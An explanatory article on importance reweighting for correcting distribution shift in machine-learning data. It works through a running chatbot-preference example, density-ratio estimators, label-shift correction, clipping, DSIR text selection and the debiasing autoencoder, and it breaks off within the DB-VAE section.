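# Importance reweighting for correcting skew in machine learning training and preference data

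## What is importance reweighting, and when is it exactly right?

Importance reweighting is a statistical technique for learning from data whose composition differs from that of the population of interest. A machine-learning model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its average error, or loss, over a set of examples. If some kinds of example are too common in that set, the model fits them at the expense of the rest. Importance reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by an importance weight, which is large for kinds of example that are too rare in the data and small for those that are too common. Survey statisticians have used the same technique since the 1940s, and machine-learning researchers adopted it around 2000.

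Skew is a gap between the training distribution, which produced the collected data, and the target distribution, on which the developers want the model to do well. Whether a data set is skewed therefore depends on the model's purpose. A data set that is 90% English is skewed for a service with half its users outside the English-speaking world, but not for one whose users are 90% English speakers.

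Average accuracy can hide much of the damage from skewed training data. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated a population of four groups and tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on equal numbers from each. When two of the groups made up 90% of the training data, accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% in the worst one.

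Suppose a company collects 1,000 comparisons, in each of which a user picks the better of two chatbot answers. English-language users supply 900 comparisons and prefer the longer answer 70% of the time. Other users supply 100 and prefer it 40% of the time. The raw share for the longer answer is (630 + 40) / 1,000, or 67%. But the company expects half of its future users to come from each group, and in that population the share would be 55%. To recover this figure from the data, the company weights each English-language comparison by 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.556 and each of the others by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Each group then has a total weight of 500, and the weighted share is 55%.

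### The identity behind the weights

Write $p$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the target distribution and $\ell(x,y)$ for the model's loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the unweighted average loss. That average estimates the expected loss, or risk, under $p$, whereas the developers care about the risk under $q$. One line of algebra connects the two:

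$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int \ell(x,y)\, q(x,y)\, dx\, dy = \int \ell(x,y)\, \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\, p(x,y)\, dx\, dy = \mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}.$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $p$. The fraction $w$ is the density ratio, and the target risk equals the training average of the density ratio times the loss. The argument holds for any model or loss function. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes this manipulation as importance sampling, a method from the early 1950s for estimating an average under one distribution using samples from another.

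Nobody knows the joint density of, say, all conversations and all verdicts on them. In practice the weights therefore rest on some factor $z$, a property of examples such as language, topic or skin tone, and the derivation needs more steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell\right] = \sum_z p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell \mid z] = \sum_z q(z)\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell \mid z] = \sum_z q(z)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell \mid z] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ell].$$

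Survey statisticians reached this result in a different way. As de Waal and Scholtus (2023) recount in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 that weighting each sampled unit by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample gives unbiased estimates of population totals. The probabilities can be unequal, but the statistician must know them and none can be zero. Hansen and Hurwitz had an analogous result in 1943 for sampling with replacement.

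The two kinds of weight are the same up to a constant factor. Let $s = 1$ mark the examples that enter the training set. Kimura and Hino report a theorem by Zadrozny (2004) that the correct weight is $P(s=1)/P(s=1 \mid x)$, which is the inverse inclusion probability multiplied by a constant. By Bayes' rule, this equals the density of $x$ in the population divided by its density among the selected examples. In the running example, an English-language comparison is nine times as likely to enter the data as a non-English one, relative to their shares of the target, so its weight is one-ninth as large.

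Unlike survey designers, machine learning developers usually do not know the inclusion probabilities. De Waal and Scholtus discuss the same problem with opt-in online surveys and other samples that have no known design, which are likely to be selective to an unknown degree. Most training sets are of this kind, so developers have to estimate the ratio.

### Overlap and ignorability

Two of the equalities above each need an assumption. Cancelling $p(z)$ requires overlap, which means that $p(z)$ is positive wherever $q(z)$ is, so every kind of example in the target distribution can occur in the training distribution. Replacing $\mathbb{E}_p[\ell \mid z]$ with $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell \mid z]$ requires ignorability, which means that among examples with the same factors, being in the training data is unrelated to the outcome or loss.

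Overlap requires only that every kind of example in the target also occurs in training. A kind that occurs only in training gets a weight of zero, and *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) notes that this amounts to discarding it. Weighting can't correct for a kind that is missing from training. If the company had no comparisons from its other users, their weight would be 0.5 / 0, and no choice of weights on the English-language comparisons could reliably bring the estimate down from 70%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this situation attribute generalization and treats it as a separate type of shift, in which a model can succeed only by learning features that carry over to groups absent from training. One of the paper's twelve benchmark data sets, the image collection NICO++, has groups with no training examples.

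Near-failures are more common than outright failures. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Yang and colleagues also use, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images and the largest has 3,498. If the target distribution has equal groups, each image in the smallest group gets about 62 times the weight of each image in the largest.

Ignorability comes from causal inference. In 1983 Rosenbaum and Rubin called treatment assignment strongly ignorable if, among patients with the same measured characteristics, it is independent of how each patient would fare with or without treatment, and every patient has some chance of either. Autenrieth and colleagues replace treatment with membership in the training set. An example has the same label whether or not someone collected it, so there is no treatment effect to estimate. The assumption still requires the measured characteristics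 to account for any link between selection and outcome. The literature on missing data has an assumption of the same form, and *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that both versions translate into the machine-learning setting.

For the company, ignorability means that the 100 other users in the data like long answers as often as the other users it will serve. If those 100 were mostly programmers, and programmers like short answers, then occupation would be an omitted factor and the 55% figure would be wrong, but nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Ignorability is also harder to check than the other condition. Counting the examples in each group reveals a missing group, but only outcomes from the target population can show directly that the 40% is wrong.

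### What changes and what stays fixed

Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift by what they assume to be the same in both distributions. The assumption determines the weight.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | distribution of inputs $x$ | label given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x)/p(x)$ |
| Label shift | distribution of labels $y$ | input given label, $p(x \mid y)$ | $q(y)/p(y)$ |
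| Shift in group proportions | share of each group $g$ | everything within each group, $p(x,y \mid g)$ | $q(g)/p(g)$ |

Correcting for the wrong type of shift can produce large errors. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier that a hospital trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still uses during a winter outbreak. The disease produces the same symptoms in both seasons, so $p(x \mid y)$ is stable, but the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. A coughing patient then has about a 0.9% probability of pneumonia in August, and about 32% if prevalence rises to 5%. Weights based on how common coughs have become would leave the estimate at 0.9%, because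 covariate shift assumes that this probability has not changed. Weights based on the label, 50 for a patient with pneumonia and 0.95 for one without, give 32%.

The running example has a shift in group proportions, which many papers call subpopulation shift. Kim and colleagues define it as two mixtures of the same group distributions with different shares. This definition includes the other two rows as special cases. If the groups are the labels, it is label shift, and if the input alone determines the group, it is covariate shift. Groups can also combine a label with another attribute, such as one type of bird against one kind of background. This helps when the background is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the target data.

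### Weighting the loss or resampling the data

Developers can apply the same correction by changing the data instead of the loss. Resampling repeats examples from small groups, drops examples from large ones, or does both, so that each group appears in its target share. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that resampling and reweighting have the same expected loss and the same expected gradient, which training uses to update the parameters.

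Weighting and resampling can still behave differently during training, because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, updates the parameters after every small random batch. Under weighting, most batches contain few minority examples, and each one has a large weight in the update. Under resampling, minority examples appear more often and their effect on the updates is more even. With the company's shares, the minority group's term in the gradient variance formula is 0.5² / 0.1 = 2.5 under weighting and 0.5 under resampling.

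An and colleagues built a one-parameter loss with two minima, the deeper of which belonged to a group that made up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, weighted training that began near the deeper minimum moved to the shallower one after a few steps, while resampled training stayed near the deeper one. When the target population is split evenly between two groups and the sample is split 90/10, their stability conditions give a maximum learning rate of 0.4 with weights and 2 with resampling. These are toy losses, but resampling also outperformed weighting in the paper's regression, classification and reinforcement-learning experiments.

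Resampling adds no information. To give the company 500 comparisons from each group, it must use each of the 100 minority comparisons five times on average. Dropping majority comparisons until the groups are equal avoids the repetition but leaves only 200 of the 1,000 comparisons. The identity does not require equal groups, and the right target shares depend on where the model will be used. Many methods set equal shares because they aim to improve worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) calls resampling to balance a simple and effective baseline, but cites earlier work in which exact balance was not the best choice for that aim.

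### What the correction costs

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, since a few heavy examples dominate it. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

*Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers, credits the effective sample size formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. In the running example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. The standard error of the estimated share rises from 1.5 percentage points to 2.6. This increase is worth accepting here because the raw estimate was 12 points off, and collecting more data of the same composition would not have corrected it.

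The small number of minority comparisons limits the effective sample size. With only 100 of them, the effective sample size would stay below 400 no matter how many English-language comparisons the company collected. Another 100 comparisons from other users would raise it to about 655.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, list the approximations behind it and object that it ignores the quantity being estimated. The company has 900 comparisons for estimating the preferences of English-language users and 100 for those of other users, but the formula gives 360 for both estimates. Its result is also never below 1, so it cannot show when a weighted estimate has infinite variance. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, add that Kish's equivalent formula for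 the increase in variance is accurate when the weighting variable has little to do with the outcome. Language has a good deal to do with the outcome here, but 360 is still close to the result of a direct calculation with fixed group sizes, which is about 376.

Extreme weights can make the correction unstable in finite samples, the problem that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) starts from. A common compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of one half, the company's estimate would be 62.5%, with an effective sample size of 800. That estimate would remain 7.5 points too high no matter how much data the company collected, and it would have a lower mean squared error than the full correction only in a sample of fewer than about 70 comparisons.

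### From comparisons to reward models

Developers of chatbots use such comparisons for training. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label saying which one the user preferred. From many pairs the developers train a reward model, which gives a response a score, and they then train the policy, the language model that produces the responses, to earn high scores. The link between scores and choices usually comes from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and a reward model $r$, the probability that a user prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

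$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$ when $a$ is the preferred response. Reweighting multiplies this loss by the pair's weight. The identity applies as before, with the whole pair as the example.

Suppose a reward model gives the longer answer a fixed bonus and uses no other information. Standard training on the 1,000 comparisons sets the bonus at log(0.67 / 0.33) = 0.71. Weighted training sets it at log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, so a policy would gain far less reward by padding its answers.

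If the reward model instead has a separate bonus for each language group, it learns 0.85 for English-language users and −0.41 for the others. These values are the same under any positive weights, because fitting one group doesn't constrain the fit for the other. The target risk is still a weighted average, but the weights no longer affect which model minimises it.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the best weights for a parametric model, one with a fixed set of parameters, depend on whether the model is correctly specified. If it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relationship, the density ratio is the best weight in large samples. If it is correctly specified, uniform weights are best because they avoid the precision lost by reweighting. At moderate sample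 sizes, the best weights lie in between. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extended the result to kernel ridge regression, a family that includes very flexible models. With enough data, the fitted function approaches the model's best approximation to the truth. When the model cannot represent the truth exactly, the weights determine which distribution that approximation is best for.

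## How are the weights estimated when the densities are unknown?

The company in the running example could compute its weights because it knew the share of each language group in its data and among its future users. Developers often lack both figures, and may not even know which groups matter. What they usually do have is a sample of unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, such as prompts that users sent during a pilot. Under covariate shift these inputs are enough, because the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ does not involve the labels. (The ratio between two language model policies needs no estimation at all, since each model computes the probability of its own responses.)

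### Why dividing two density estimates works badly

One way to estimate the weights is to estimate $q$ from the target inputs and $p$ from the training inputs, then divide the first estimate by the second. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) rejects this method because densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. A histogram with ten bins per feature has 100 cells for two features and $10^{20}$ for twenty, so with twenty features almost every cell would be empty in any real data set.

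Liu and Guo (2026) point out in *Learning under Target Shift* that dividing the estimated densities then amplifies errors wherever the training density is close to zero. Suppose that at some point $q$ is 0.01 and the training density $p$ is 0.001, so the true ratio is 10. An error of 0.0005 in $q$ moves the estimated ratio to 9.5 or 10.5. The same error in $p$ moves it to 6.7 or 20.

The ratio can be much simpler than either density. A density for user prompts would have to describe everything people write, whereas the ratio in the running example takes only two values. Direct methods therefore estimate the ratio without estimating the densities. But *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) observes that the ratio is itself a probability density relative to the training distribution, so estimating it can be just as hard. Direct methods are useful when the two distributions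 differ in a fairly simple way.

### Telling target data from training data

The earliest direct methods turned the problem into classification. Developers pool $n_p$ training inputs with $n_q$ target inputs, mark which sample each input came from, and train a classifier such as logistic regression to predict the mark. Write $c(x)$ for the predicted probability that $x$ came from the target sample. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives

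$$c(x) = \frac{n_q\, q(x)}{n_q\, q(x) + n_p\, p(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{n_p}{n_q}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

Suppose the company pools its 1,000 comparisons with 200 pilot prompts, 100 from each language group. The pool contains 1,000 English-language items, 100 of them from the pilot, so a well-fitted classifier gives each a 0.1 probability of coming from the pilot. The odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111, and multiplying by 1,000 / 200 = 5 gives a weight of 0.556. Half of the other 200 items are from the pilot, so their odds are 1 and their weight is 5. These are the weights the company found earlier from the known shares. Omitting the factor of 5 would not change which model minimises the weighted loss, but it would reduce every weight, and therefore the estimate of the target risk, to a fifth of its correct value.

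The classifier must produce accurate probabilities, which is a stricter requirement than sorting inputs correctly. When $c(x)$ goes from 0.98 to 0.99, the odds roughly double, from 49 to 99. A very flexible classifier may also find an incidental difference between the samples, such as the format of a timestamp, and separate them perfectly, which gives every training example a weight near zero. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) add in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that the theory behind classifier-based ratios typically makes the strong assumption that the true ratio has a parametric form.

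### Fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching looks for weights that give the training sample the same average features as the target sample. With language as the only feature, the company would need $0.9\,w = 0.5$ for English-language comparisons, which again gives 0.556. Matching a few averages does not pin down the ratio in general, as Kimura and Hino warn, so the method uses a kernel $K(x,x')$, a measure of similarity between two inputs that implicitly defines a very large set of features. In the notation of this section, the problem that Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, set out is

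$$\min_{w}\ \Big\| \mathbb{E}_q[K(x,\cdot)] - \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)K(x,\cdot)] \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)] = 1,\ w(x)\ge 0.$$

On real samples this becomes a quadratic programme with one unknown weight per training example and an upper limit on each weight. Sugiyama and colleagues objected that the method gives weights only at the training inputs, so developers cannot test a kernel width on held-out data. They also cannot pick the width that gives the final model the best cross-validation score, because under covariate shift that score needs weighting too.

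The alternative in Sugiyama and colleagues is KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure. It models the ratio as a sum of bump-shaped functions, $\hat w(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l \varphi_l(x)$, with coefficients that cannot be negative. Multiplying $\hat w$ by the training density gives an estimate of the target density, and KLIEP minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true target density to that estimate. The unknown densities drop out of the optimisation, which leaves

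$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n_q} \log \hat w(x_j^{q}) \quad \text{subject to } \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} \hat w(x_i^{p}) = 1,$$

where $x_j^q$ are target inputs and $x_i^p$ are training inputs. The objective raises the ratio at the target inputs, and the constraint stops it from rising everywhere. Developers can choose the kernel width by computing the same objective on held-out target inputs, which costs them no training data. In the paper's simulations KLIEP tended to estimate the ratio better than existing methods, including one based on logistic regression.

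Least-squares fitting replaces the logarithm with a squared error. Its usual version is uLSIF, unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. The squared error seems to require the true ratio, but the identity $\mathbb{E}_p[w\,\hat w] = \mathbb{E}_q[\hat w]$ removes it:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat w] + \text{constant}.$$

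With $\hat w(x) = \beta^\top \psi(x)$ for a vector of basis functions $\psi$, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large coefficients, the solution is a single formula, $\hat\beta = (\hat H + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat h$. $\hat H$ is the average of $\psi\psi^\top$ over the training inputs, and $\hat h$ is the average of $\psi$ over the target inputs. A final step sets negative coefficients to zero. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) showed in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* that the leave-one-out cross-validation score also has an exact formula, which makes the method fast to tune.

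The penalty shrinks the largest weight most, so it pulls the estimate back towards the skewed data. In the running example, with one basis function per language group, $\hat H$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and both entries of $\hat h$ are 0.5. Without a penalty the weights are 0.556 and 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 0.5 and 2.5, and the estimated share of users who prefer the longer answer rises from 55% to 59.3%.

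Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori later placed existing estimators in one framework, in which each minimises a Bregman divergence, one of a family of error measures that includes squared error. All of these estimators can become unstable when $p$ and $q$ are far apart. One response is to insert an intermediate distribution $m$ and estimate $q/p$ as $(q/m)(m/p)$, or to use a longer chain of intermediate distributions. Kimura and Bondell (2024), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds*, studied which path such a chain should follow and reported better estimates than with simple mixtures. Lengthening their chain from 10 steps to 100 reduced the mean absolute error only from 35.4 to 34.1, which is less than the standard deviation of about 3.6 between trials at 10 steps.

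### Label shift: solving for the new proportions

Under label shift the weight is $q(y)/p(y)$, and the target labels are exactly what developers lack. Lipton and colleagues recover the weights from the predictions of an existing classifier $f$. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability, in the training distribution, that $f$ predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$. Let $b_i$ be the share of target inputs for which $f$ predicts $i$. Because inputs with a given label look the same in both distributions,

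$$b_i = \sum_j P(f(x)=i \mid y=j)\, q(y=j) = \sum_j C_{ij}\, w_j, \qquad \text{or } Cw = b.$$

The matrix $C$ is the classifier's confusion matrix, which developers can measure on labelled training data, and $b$ needs only unlabelled target data.

In the pneumonia example, coughing can serve as the classifier's prediction, since 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of the others do. If 14% of winter patients cough, the winter prevalence $\pi$ must satisfy $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.14$, so $\pi$ is 5%. Dividing the winter proportions of patients with and without pneumonia by the August proportions gives the same weights as before, 50 and 0.95, and requires no winter diagnoses.

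The classifier need not be accurate, but it must respond differently to different classes. Here a one-point error in the share of coughing patients shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.25 points. If 15% of pneumonia patients coughed instead of 90%, the same error would shift it by 20 points. The error bound that Kimura and Hino quote for the method has the same form: the squared error in the weights is at most proportional to

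$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, $k$ is the number of classes, and $n$ and $m$ are the training and target sample sizes.

A more serious danger is that label shift may not hold. Suppose pneumonia stays at 0.1% but a wave of colds raises coughing among the other patients from 10% to 14%. The equation would still estimate pneumonia's prevalence at about 5%, and the hospital would wrongly multiply the weight of its pneumonia cases by 50.

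Liu and Guo's review places the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues between two others. The earlier one, an expectation-maximisation algorithm from 2002, needs a classifier with calibrated probabilities. The confusion-matrix method dropped that requirement, and *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) then added regularisation. The 2019 paper's bound on the final classifier's error grows with the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$. For the hospital, this moment is about 3.4, and roughly three-quarters of it comes from the one patient in a thousand whose weight is 50.

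### Large weights and the bound of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri

Even perfectly known weights can fail. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, set estimation error aside and asked how far the weighted training loss can stray from the target risk. Write $d_2$ for $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$. Since the weights average 1, their variance is $d_2 - 1$. For one fixed model $h$, a loss between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than $M$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

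$$R(h) \le \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$R(h)$ is the target risk and $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted average loss on $n$ training examples. In the running example, $M$ is 5 and $d_2$ is 2.78, so at 95% confidence the target risk exceeds the weighted loss by at most 0.14. With 1,000 examples drawn from the target distribution, the gap would be at most 0.08. The largest weight appears only in a term that shrinks like $1/n$, while $d_2$ is in the dominant term. The effective sample size is therefore $n/d_2$, which is again 360. A matching lower bound confirms the dependence on $d_2$. Under mild conditions, the weighted loss of some model differs from its target risk by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/4n}$, with a fixed probability that does not depend on $n$.

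The weights often have no upper bound. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.05. They are almost indistinguishable, yet the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tail. The huge weights are harmless here because they fall where neither distribution produces much data, and $d_2$ is only 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues proved a guarantee for such cases that requires only a finite $d_2$, but its rate is $n^{-3/8}$, slower than $n^{-1/2}$.

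When $d_2$ is infinite, weighting can fail outright. For normal distributions, $d_2$ is infinite when the training data's standard deviation is no more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on two-dimensional mixtures of normal distributions with ratios above and below this threshold. Learning succeeded fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, because a few extreme points had nearly all the weight.

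### Clipping and the relative density ratio

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. The relative density ratio instead changes the denominator to a mixture of the two distributions:

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\alpha\, q(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\, w(x) + 1 - \alpha}.$$

The relative density ratio can never exceed $1/\alpha$, and it equals the ordinary ratio when $\alpha = 0$. Developers can fit it directly by least squares, whereas clipping requires first estimating the unstable ordinary ratio. Both remedies make the estimates more precise but add bias, as the company's figures show.

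| Weights | English-language | Other | Estimated share preferring the longer answer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1,000 |
| Density ratio | 0.556 | 5 | 55% | 360 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.556 | 2 | 61.4% | 723 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 0.581 | 3.57 | 57.8% | 491 |
| Relative, α = 0.5 | 0.714 | 1.67 | 63.8% | 889 |

Each row gives the correct estimate for some population. For example, clipping at 2 gives the English-language comparisons 71% of the total weight, so 61.4% is the correct estimate for a service with 71% English-language users. To remove the bias, developers have to raise the cap or lower $\alpha$ as the sample grows. Cortes and colleagues caution that clipping does not always improve performance.

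### Three results from 2026

Liu and colleagues use the relative ratio to estimate $w$ when it is unbounded. They estimate $w_\alpha$, truncate the estimate at a point just below $1/\alpha$ that rises with the sample size, and then invert the formula above to recover $w$. Their guarantee covers ratios with no upper limit, provided that a moment of order higher than two is finite. If all moments are finite, matching the near-optimal rate achievable with known weights takes about $n^{1+1/(2\iota)}$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution for $n$ labelled examples, where $\iota$ measures how smooth the relative ratio is. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples require some 32,000 unlabelled inputs when $\iota = 1$ and a million when $\iota = 1/2$. Unlabelled text is easy enough to obtain that this is realistic in language applications. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation,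 truncation and inversion each leave some bias in the estimate.

Continuous target shift is label shift for numerical outcomes, such as a price or a blood pressure. The weight is then a function $w(y)$ instead of a short list of numbers, and no confusion matrix exists. Liu and Guo solve

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w(y)\,K(x,\cdot)] = \mathbb{E}_q[K(x,\cdot)],$$

which is kernel mean matching with weights that depend only on the outcome. The problem is hard when different outcomes produce nearly identical inputs, since the inputs then carry little information about which outcomes have become more common. The paper proves the first explicit finite-sample convergence rate for such an estimator and shows that the rate is the best possible under its assumptions. But the data requirement is harsher than for covariate shift, because this time the sample for estimating the ratio must include labelled pairs.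 With a smoothness of 1, keeping the optimal rate for a regression on 1,000 examples takes on the order of a million.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, replace individual labels with two unlabelled sets that have known, different shares of positive examples. If the shares are 80% and 20%, and $A$ and $B$ are the average values of some quantity in the two sets, its average among the positives is $(0.8A - 0.2B)/0.6$. The same algebra gives the weighted loss and the least-squares objective for the relative ratio. A small pair of such sets from the target distribution provides some information about labels there, so the method needs no assumption about the type of shift. It also alternates between updating the weights and the classifier, with a shared network extracting the features. Lu and colleagues had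 recommended this kind of alternation for complex data, where errors from a separate weighting step carry over into training.

The gains were modest in the paper's main experiments, which used 5,000 training inputs and 100 to 300 from the target distribution. Compared with the same method without weights, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.9 percentage points, and only one of the seven comparisons showed a gain of more than a point. The one loss was on a diabetes survey, where the training data came from white non-Hispanic respondents and the target data from other racial groups. This was the only shift tested that the researchers had not constructed themselves.

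### Resampling text for language models

Language model developers face the estimation problem at its largest scale when they choose pretraining text from the web. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) addressed it in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, which introduced a method called DSIR. The target is a small sample of desirable text, such as Wikipedia and books. DSIR reduces each document to counts of its words and word pairs, which a hash function assigns to 10,000 buckets. It then estimates how often each bucket occurs in the target text and in the raw text, and scores a document by

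$$\log \hat w(x) = \sum_{b} n_b(x)\,\log\frac{\hat q_b}{\hat p_b},$$

where $n_b(x)$ is the document's count in bucket $b$. Finally it draws documents without replacement, with probabilities that depend on these weights.

This method divides one density estimate by another, which works badly in high dimensions. It is feasible here because the model treats words as independent and has only 10,000 frequencies to estimate for each density. However, the independence assumption makes the weights extreme. A document with 500 entries, each 1% more common in the target text, gets a weight of about 145.

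DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, in 4.5 hours. General-purpose models pretrained on its selections scored 2 to 2.5 points higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than those trained on random or heuristically filtered text. For eight specialised domains, its selections worked about as well as those made by experts.

Later tests were less favourable. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024) found that choosing text for its similarity to high-quality sources, using DSIR and other methods, often did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. Their own method estimates how each candidate document affects the trained model's loss on the target tasks, which similarity does not measure. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared filters under fixed training recipes and got the best results from a simple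 text classifier. They trained it to separate instruction-style answers and popular Reddit explanations from ordinary web pages, and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. Such a classifier could supply density ratios, but a cut-off discards them. It keeps the documents most typical of the reference text and is not designed to reproduce that text's mix of topics.

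## How does a debiasing autoencoder reweight data without group labels?

The company in the running example knew each user's language, but photographs rarely come with a record of skin tone, head angle or lighting. Adding these labels by hand is slow, and annotators label only the properties that someone thought to ask about. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, January 2019) proposed a method that needs no such labels, called a debiasing variational autoencoder (DB-VAE). The network learns factors from the images while it learns to detect faces, and it trains more often on images whose factors are rare.

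Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) had already used this rule for choosing images in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*. They applied it to about four hours of driving around Boston, most of it on straight roads, and their network reached a given loss in roughly half as many training steps as without resampling. They measured that loss on the original mix of footage, which was the mix they cared about, so resampling served only to speed up training. The 2019 paper used the same rule to correct a skew.

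### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks: an encoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder that approximately rebuilds the input from them. Training needs no labels because the correct output is the input itself. Since there are few latent variables, reconstruction is most accurate when they record properties that affect many pixels of an image, such as the direction of the light.

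In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each latent variable a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ instead of a single value. The decoder receives a random draw, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Since all the randomness is in $\varepsilon_j$, the gradient can still pass through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to the encoder.

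A VAE minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for moving the latent variables away from a standard normal distribution. For $k$ latent variables the penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$L_{KL} = \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

The KL divergence term is zero when the encoder gives every latent variable a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, but then the latent variables carry no information about the image. Changing one variable to a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the term to 2.3. This lowers the total loss only if the reconstruction error falls by more than that, after weighting the two terms.

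### Adding a classifier

The DB-VAE has one further encoder output, $\hat y$, the predicted probability that the image shows a face. With 100 latent variables the encoder therefore produces 201 numbers. The loss has three parts:

$$L = c_1 L_y(y,\hat y) + I(y)\left[c_2 \lVert x - \hat x\rVert + c_3 L_{KL}\right].$$

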